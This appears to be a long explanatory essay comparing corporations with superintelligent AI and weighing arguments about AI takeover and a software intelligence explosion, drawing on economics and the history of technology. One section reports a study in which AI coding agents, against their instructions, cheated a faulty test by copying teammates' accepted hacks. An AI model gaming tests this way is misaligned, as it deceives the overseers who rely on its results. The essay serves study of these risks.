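Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a system might greatly exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than a person, a collective superintelligence combines many minds, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than any person can. AISafety.info, an introductory website, applies the distinction to corporations. They come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves that term for groups much more powerful than any that exist today. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands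 of places at once, because people can work on the parts of these jobs separately. But ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity, as Einstein did.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes the same point with the board game Go. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked its best player, but it could not have played far above that person's level, so it would have lost to the world champion.

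Simple statistics show why adding people helps so little with a task that can't be divided. Suppose each employee proposes one strategy, the proposals' scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the firm always picks the best.

| People making proposals | Expected score of the best proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 |

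The first ten people add 23 points, but going from 10,000 people to a million adds only 15. A single mind whose ordinary proposals scored 160 would usually do better than the firm of 10,000. A real firm would do worse than the one in the table, because people with similar training have similar ideas and managers don't always recognise the best one. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators first took one of its best moves for a mistake, and a committee of human players would probably have voted against it.

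The table also assumes that extremely good ideas are as rare as a bell curve implies. In a field where a few ideas are worth thousands of times as much as the rest, asking many people would help much more. People can also build on one another's work instead of only submitting rival proposals. Einstein drew on earlier physics, and ten thousand average physicists might have reached relativity eventually. Nobody has tested whether they would, so the distinction between collective and quality superintelligence is less clear than it appears in the example.

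Corporations are more clearly limited in speed. A company can write a lot of software in a year by dividing the work, but no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. Some steps have to wait for others, and each step takes at least as long as a person needs to do it. Governments can therefore usually respond to what companies do, although governments are slow themselves.

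### Does the case for AI catastrophe prove too much?

Grace uses corporations to challenge the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. In her summary, AI systems will probably pursue goals, most of those goals will conflict badly with what people want, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She then rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system".

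The argument that AI will take control of the future from humans can also be made about corporations. Companies that pursue goals tend to make more money, so the market favours them. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals that society would choose. A company that maximises revenue may be useful for years while it gathers the influence to do serious harm, and a large company can do things far beyond any individual's ability. The argument implies that corporations will take control of the future from humans. Grace thinks these problems are real, but most people don't regard corporations as a threat to human survival. If the argument fails for corporations, it needs something more to succeed for AI.

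Arbital offers several reasons why corporations are less dangerous than a very capable AI system would be. Corporations far outperform individuals mainly at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an aircraft. Planning a company's overall strategy seems to be more like playing Go, which is hard to divide among people, so companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. They also do little to improve how they think. Few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and even an ambitious company cannot redesign its executives' brains.

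Companies also depend on people with their own interests. Arbital cites tobacco companies as firms that have acted like psychopaths, but their employees would object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. Managers who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, even if the shareholders might gain. Every company also has to deal with governments, customers and other companies, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff.

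Arbital contrasts such a company with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. None of the AI's workers would refuse to take part, and it could run many copies of itself that cooperated perfectly, think much faster than its opponents, and improve its own mental algorithms.

These are good reasons not to treat corporations as a model for an AI system of that kind. But Grace had already suggested that corporations might be safe because they consist of humans, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. Her complaint is that the argument about AI must then mention these limits and show that AI systems would escape them. Arbital's reply mostly does what she asks. It does less to show that earlier systems, only slightly better than their users and surrounded by rivals with similar tools, would be much harder to control than a large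 company. (How far one project could outgrow those rivals is a separate question.)

### A company that took over a country

Grace's objection assumes that people have been able to control corporations, but the English East India Company is an exception. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 about 3,000 of its men, led by Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal and his army of around 50,000. Clive had secretly arranged for one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, to stand aside, and the Company then made Mir Jafar ruler. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and controlled much of the subcontinent.

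The Company's rule was a disaster for many of its subjects. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the Company kept demanding taxes. Estimates of the death toll range from over a million to ten million.

The East India Company shows that a corporation can seize power. It relied on human beings, but it could find soldiers, bankers and local allies who gained from helping it. It had money, disciplined troops and a talent for exploiting other people's quarrels, and the Mughal Empire was already breaking up, so it didn't need a strategy that no human could have thought of.

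But unlike a modern firm acting alone, the Company had a royal charter that gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia, and the British navy and army helped it fight. Because its directors lived in London, Parliament could control them in a way that the people of Bengal could not. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773, after the Company ran short of money and asked the government for a loan. Part of the trouble was that many of its officials had been making fortunes at its expense. Their conduct supports Arbital's point that the people in a company do not all pursue the same goals.

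Refusal did matter in the end, when much of the Company's army in northern India rebelled in 1857. Britain put down the revolt with terrible loss of life, and in 1858 the government took over the Company's territories. The takeover came 101 years after Clive's victory, so the people who were supposed to restrain the Company could take a long time to do it. This history is only partly reassuring for anyone who hopes that human staff will stop a dangerous organisation, because many people will help an organisation dominate others as long as they expect to benefit.

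### Which limits would AI systems escape?

Human groups waste much of their ability, and Yudkowsky thinks AI systems could avoid a lot of the waste. In 2013 he estimated humanity's total computing power at roughly 10²⁶ operations a second, based on seven billion people with 100 billion neurons each, a thousand connections per neuron and about 100 signals a second. A project that needed this much computing power to compete with humanity would have little chance.

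Yudkowsky argues the useful total is far smaller. Most people aren't scientists, and scientists sleep, attend meetings and spend years learning what others already know. If only one person in 1,000 works on the relevant problem, for a quarter of the hours in a week, and half of this work repeats what someone else has done, then one part in 8,000 of the original figure remains. These fractions are invented, but he suspects the real waste is so large that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy enough computing power to match what remains.

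Yudkowsky expects Hanson to ask why AI systems would not also have to spend most of their time earning a living. He answers that a person doing simple work still needs a whole brain, whereas an AI system could do it with a small part of its computing power. Hanson could reply that other AI systems would compete for the same work and drive down the pay. Yudkowsky's response depends on one project being well ahead of the others, which is what he and Hanson disagree about.

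Yudkowsky also expects AI systems to gain from copying their skills and themselves. Copying would help most with work that divides easily, and less when a firm wants many different ideas, because copies of one system may all make the same suggestion. The calculation in the table works only if the proposals vary.

Coase's reasoning suggests that cheaper communication could either enlarge organisations or shrink them. If AI managers can supervise a million workers without losing track of what they do, a firm could grow much larger. But AI agents could also find suppliers, compare prices and write contracts in seconds, which would make it cheaper to buy from outside and could lead firms to do less in-house.

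### When one agent cheats

AI agents that learn from one another may also learn the wrong things. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. "Reward hacking" means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

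In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The following results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
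| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejecting cheats was not enough to prevent more of them. Other agents could still read the rejected work in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there then cheated too.

Cheating could also start without an example. When agents worked in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a single sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone that read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read the sentence.

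Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Imitation may not explain all of this, because in another experiment some agents also cheated after seeing honest teammates fail.

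Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. This is a version of Coase's problem with management. The shared record spreads good solutions to the whole team at once, along with any bad one a supervisor approves.

The habit did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Copying a trick that makes code pass is also very different from joining a plan to seize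 power, so the results show that bad behaviour can spread between AI agents, but not that every kind of misconduct would.

The response depended heavily on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model in another study, so the ranking may depend on the task.

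Some argue that corporations are safe because their staff can refuse orders. Human employees differ from one another, so some may refuse while others obey. In 1857, for example, some of the East India Company's regiments rebelled while others stayed loyal. Copies of one AI model are much more alike, so they may all respond the same way. If the staff were copies of a model that behaved like Opus 5.5, every worker might refuse an improper order, but if they were copies of a model like Luna, nearly every worker might go along once the first had done so without punishment.

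## Does more research effort bring proportionally more progress?

A million AI researchers may not make discoveries a million times as fast as one. Some may repeat one another's work, and together they may soon use up the easiest ideas. The history of technology offers a rough test, because the number of human researchers has grown enormously since the 1930s.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure research productivity, which they define as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a battery by 5% a year, and a decade later the same rate of improvement takes 200, research productivity has halved. To count researchers, they usually divide research spending by the average income of American men with degrees. Money for equipment therefore counts as extra researchers, and a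 less able recruit on a low salary counts as less than one researcher.

### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year. By 2014 the industry was using 18 times as much research effort to maintain that rate, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
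|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 6- to 16-fold | 8- to 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | 5- to 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

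The ranges come from different ways of counting effort. For crops, the larger figures include only research on better seeds, while the smaller ones also include research on protecting plants from pests and weeds. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by scientific publications instead of money, counting either all publications or only those reporting clinical trials. They measured progress in years of life saved. Each published trial on breast cancer was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but less than one by 2006.

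The decline in research productivity has exceptions. Productivity rose for cotton between 1969 and 2009 if research on crop protection is included, and it rose in cancer research for about a decade before falling. The estimated size of the decline also depends on which companies' spending is counted, and for the chip industry it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold. But research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms that Bloom and colleagues examined, so the general decline is hard to dispute.

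The interpretation of this decline depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage improvements as equal progress, and they admit that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If progress is measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, returns to chip research rose. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. There were 18 times as many researchers in 2014, so each one was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as a researcher in 1971.

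How much harder research gets also depends on how far the technology has advanced. Chip research became so much harder because chips improved so much, not because each step made the next one unusually difficult. For every 1% that chips improved, research productivity fell by only 0.2%, compared with 3.4% for every 1% improvement in the whole economy's productivity and between 4.5% and 7.2% for corn.

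### Harder problems or wasteful science?

One explanation for the decline is that the problems get harder. Nobody can make the same discovery twice, and people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Yudkowsky puts more of the blame on the way humans do science, which he thinks is bad at getting more progress from more people. New scientists have to slowly learn what others already know.

Some of the evidence fits his view. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent later in life and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they can add anything new. Copies of an AI system would avoid this delay. Established firms may also have moved research money into defending their market position.

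But duplicated work cannot explain the whole decline. Suppose researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that quadrupling their number only doubles what they achieve. An 18-fold rise in effort should still have made chips improve about four times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, but it didn't. For duplication to explain the whole decline, the extra researchers would have had to achieve nothing, and it is hard to believe that competing companies would have kept paying them for 43 years.

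A sudden change in funding would help to show whether returns diminish because problems get harder or because a field uses extra people poorly. If a government doubled the number of researchers overnight, the problems would be no harder than before, so any shortfall from a doubling of progress would reflect poor use of the extra people. If the number of researchers then stayed constant and progress slowed year after year, harder problems would be the likely cause. The test might exaggerate the waste, since a field can absorb newcomers more easily when they arrive gradually.

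AI systems make a cleaner test possible. A company could give the same unsolved problem to one copy of a system, to ten copies and to a hundred, with the same computing power for each copy, and compare their progress. Nobody can do this with people, because no two scientists know exactly the same things.

### When the researchers are software

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains the feedback with an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes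 only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Progress slows down if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the one before, and speeds up if it takes fewer than that.

Economists put the same idea in a formula. If A is the efficiency of the software and L is research effort, then

growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by 19% if λ is 0.25. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves.

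Better technology does not by itself increase L when people do the research. But if AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of computers, L grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of systems that can run. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is larger than 1.

The table works through two cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

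| | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth rate after A has quadrupled | 1.41 times the original | 0.71 times the original |
| Second doubling takes | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling takes | 8.5 months | 17.0 months |
| Fourth doubling takes | 7.1 months | 20.2 months |

In the faster case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about six years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

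Progress continues when r is below 1, and can still be fast for a while, whereas it eventually stops when the multiplication factor k is below 1. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and r is 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

Data from periods of steady growth can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not the two numbers separately. Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year while research effort grows by 4%. The ratio, r, is then 0.5, but λ could be 1 and β could be 2, or λ could be 0.25 and β could be 0.5. If the problems are hard (β = 2) and people already work together perfectly (λ = 1), better teamwork will not help. If the problems are easier (β = 0.5) but people work together badly (λ = 0.25), AI copies that cooperate well might raise λ to 0.75, and r would rise to 1.5. Yudkowsky's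 explanation of the historical decline is therefore much more favourable to an intelligence explosion than the view that problems get harder, even if both fit past data equally well.

If λ is 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole American economy. Progress in chips did not become explosive because people did most of the research, and their number did not rise automatically as chips improved. The figures also count spending on equipment, so r would be lower if only the supply of researchers grew.

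### Estimates for AI software

The simplest estimate of r for AI compares how fast software improves with how fast the research workforce grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year and laboratories' research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

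Small changes in the data would move r to either side of it. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, r would be about 0.5. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability falls about sixfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. Counting staff leaves out the research that AI systems already do. If total effort has grown faster than the number of employees, the true r is lower than calculated.

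The most detailed data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Volunteers propose changes, and the project tests whether each one makes the program play better. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the number of tests as a measure of effort and converts each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value slightly above 1.

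| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, AI software with fixed hardware | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Tadepalli, cost of running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The higher estimates rest on thinner data. In four fields outside chess, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of people who had published relevant papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes the evidence for an r above 1 as suggestive but highly uncertain. Forethought started from a best guess of 1 to 4, which allowed for improvements that the measurements miss, such as better ways of using a model after training. It then lowered the range to 0.5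 to 2 because its scenario holds hardware fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences they are meant to settle.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later Forethought paper, estimates a chance of about 60% that progress would keep accelerating after AI took over the research. It also estimates that the number of AI researchers would immediately speed up progress by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. If that median is roughly right, even someone pessimistic about r should expect a burst of progress.

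Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how fast progress could accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as now after about a year and a half.

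A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, whereas most economists expect it to less than double the rate, because researchers duplicate work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the calculation depends much more on whether r is above 1, and stays there, than on the exact value of λ.

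### More workers or better ones?

All these estimates treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore models research as a set of tasks and separates the share of tasks that AI systems can do from how efficiently they do them.

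For growth to keep accelerating, the efficiency of AI systems and the range of tasks they can do must both improve quickly. If the systems become more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, progress is limited by the humans who do the rest. If they take on new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more work. Tadepalli estimates that the range of tasks is growing more than fast enough, with a return of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

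He ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain numbers across their plausible ranges, and growth kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. His estimate for the range of tasks assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. METR's results do not fit that assumption well, since GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length.

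### Do experiments need more computers?

AI may soon make it much cheaper to think through research ideas than to test them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already produce enough text each day to match the work of about 20 million full-time researchers, if its systems were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If every idea needed a day's test on 1,000 chips, a laboratory with 10,000 chips could test ten ideas a day, whether it had a hundred researchers or 20 million.

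At the other extreme, better thinking could replace most of the tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware can happen only if thought is a good substitute for computing power and AI improves itself faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a parameter ρ, which is negative when the supply of each input limits what the other can add. If thought and computing power have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, even unlimited thought can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). The limit is 4-fold at ρ = −0.5, 32-fold at −0.2 and 1,024-fold at −0.1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses −0.2 as an example and quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for AI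 research. A 32-fold limit would eventually stop an explosion, but only after software progress had become fast enough to fit a decade of progress at today's pace into about four months.

Forethought gives several reasons to think that a shortage of chips would not stop progress. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With enough AI researchers to check every design, laboratories could avoid wasting chips on flawed experiments.

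More efficient software lets a laboratory run more useful experiments only if small experiments remain informative. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But it will also use the better software to train a more capable system on all its chips, and if only tests close to that system's size are worth running, it can run no more of them than before. Some of the best ideas do depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big systems than in small ones.

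Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's limited data that an explosion on fixed hardware is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is still unknown whether they must. The question also affects the estimates of r, which come from years when laboratories were rapidly buying more chips. Some of the progress those estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the chips.

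Better judgement about which experiments to run could also save computing power. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems can predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

If such a system needed only half as many experiments as the best human researcher to reach the same result, a laboratory limited by its chips would gain as much as if it had twice as many chips. But good judgement about small experiments may not carry over to the largest training runs, and even a perfect researcher would need some experiments.

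Training time could also limit progress, because training a leading system can take three months or more. Forethought replies that a laboratory can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could train a system in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable.

### What the laboratories report

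AI systems already do much of the work inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI uses AI in nearly every part of the company, and that Google uses it in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. At Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

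These shares do not measure how much faster the research is going, just as coding activity turned out to be a poor guide to software releases. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

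Public measurements do not settle how much AI has sped up research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on the group's capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. But automated research is unlikely to have caused the change, because AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

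Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while AI systems took over more and more of the coding. The scores have not accelerated dramatically, but AI may still have contributed a lot. The chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep the same growth rate. If AI research is also getting harder, progress might have slowed without the help of AI systems.

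How fast AI could improve on fixed hardware also depends on how much of its recent progress came from better algorithms. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms produced 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons and growing computing power the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* gives algorithms a larger share of overall progress, perhaps 60% or 80%.

If better algorithms account for 60% of progress, a laboratory that stopped adding computing power would progress at only 60% of its present pace. To make up the difference, its AI researchers would have to improve algorithms about 1.7 times as fast as before, or about 2.2 times as fast if the share is 46%. The eightfold speed-up in Forethought's median estimate would be more than enough.

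These shares may overstate what better algorithms would achieve on fixed hardware, because researchers found many of those algorithms by running experiments on a growing supply of chips. To estimate r properly, economists would need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures.

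## Have inventions given one group sudden dominance?

Research productivity has fallen in most of the fields that economists have measured, but averages can hide a few enormous leaps, such as the atomic bomb. If such leaps are common and give the people who make them power over everyone else, a single AI project might gain that power too.

AI Impacts spent several years looking for leaps in the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking friends and readers, posting questions online and offering payment. They then looked for historical data on something each invention might have improved, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. Many suggestions had no usable data, and they ended up with 38 trends.

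To measure a jump, they calculated how many years ahead of the old trend it was. Suppose the world's longest bridge is 600 metres long and the record has been rising by 2 metres a year. Five years later, someone builds an 800-metre bridge. At the old rate, the extra 200 metres would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the bridge is 95 years early.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, from 63 events. Ten of those events caused a jump of more than a century's progress that also clearly broke with a well-established trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, which are the nine in the table and the George Washington Bridge.

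| Event | What jumped | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
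| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster and faster, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

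Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and clear jump. The researchers chose the trends by looking for jumps, so the figure isn't representative of technology in general, and AI Impacts treats it as a rough upper limit.

Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no special interest in jumps. He judged that 12 of them had made a big jump, and guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. He made these judgements quickly, mostly from encyclopedia entries. He put the chance for AI higher, at perhaps 30%, but says he had no principled way of reaching that number. Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined, in chess and image recognition, contained a jump of even ten years' progress.

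### Did the jumps bring power?

Most of the ten events gave the people behind them little or no power over anyone. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany lost the war that year. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the United States launched its first the same year.

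Jumps were also rarer in the measures that people cared about most. Grace separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its purpose or its overall value. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no large jumps in six measures of how well a product did its main job. These are small groups of hand-picked trends, but the pattern fits Christiano's argument about AI. When many people are already trying to improve something, they leave fewer big gains for one inventor to find.

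Inventions can also change the world without a sudden jump in progress. The number of books in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug had already made treatment much better.

Even a real jump may result from steady progress. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes became faster every year without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. When one finally had the range in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone who had plotted the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump.

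Dominance depends more on the gap between two groups than on how smoothly one of them progressed. A commenter on Sempere's post asks whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over centuries, but the people of Mexico encountered the improved ships all at once.

### Hanson's blacksmith

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) studied the growth of the whole economy instead of single inventions. He fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output, the oldest for two million years ago, and found that three periods of exponential growth described them well. The table compares that model with the rounder figures in his later article for IEEE Spectrum.

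| Era | Doubling time in the 1998 model | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Number of doublings, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | 10 so far |

The two figures for industry differ because, in the 1998 model, the world is still halfway through the change from farming. In that model, industry would not produce more than half of total output until about 2020, and growth would keep speeding up after that.

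The oldest figures are very uncertain. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, and he worked out economic output from population. A contributor to the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, who has built such a model, doubts that fancy mathematics adds much when the data are so bad. Still, the differences between the eras would be huge even if any of the doubling times were wrong by a factor of three.

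The people left behind fared differently in each of these changes. In the 1998 model, farming replaced foraging fairly sharply, which makes sense because farmers and foragers wanted the same land. The change to industry was more gradual because machines made farms more productive, and productive farms freed workers for factories. In his debate with Yudkowsky (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky), Hanson adds that the earliest form of life to succeed seems to have wiped out every rival, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He thinks this is mainly because information had begun to leak, so farmers could copy their neighbours in a way that early bacteria could not.

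Hanson later illustrated his view with a story about someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith who forges an industry for himself, carries it into the town square and orders everyone to obey him. But industry needed thousands of inventions, and it exists in thousands of places under thousands of owners. Hanson thinks intelligence is similarly a large collection of separate mental skills, and that no single project could therefore improve them all much faster than the rest of the world does.

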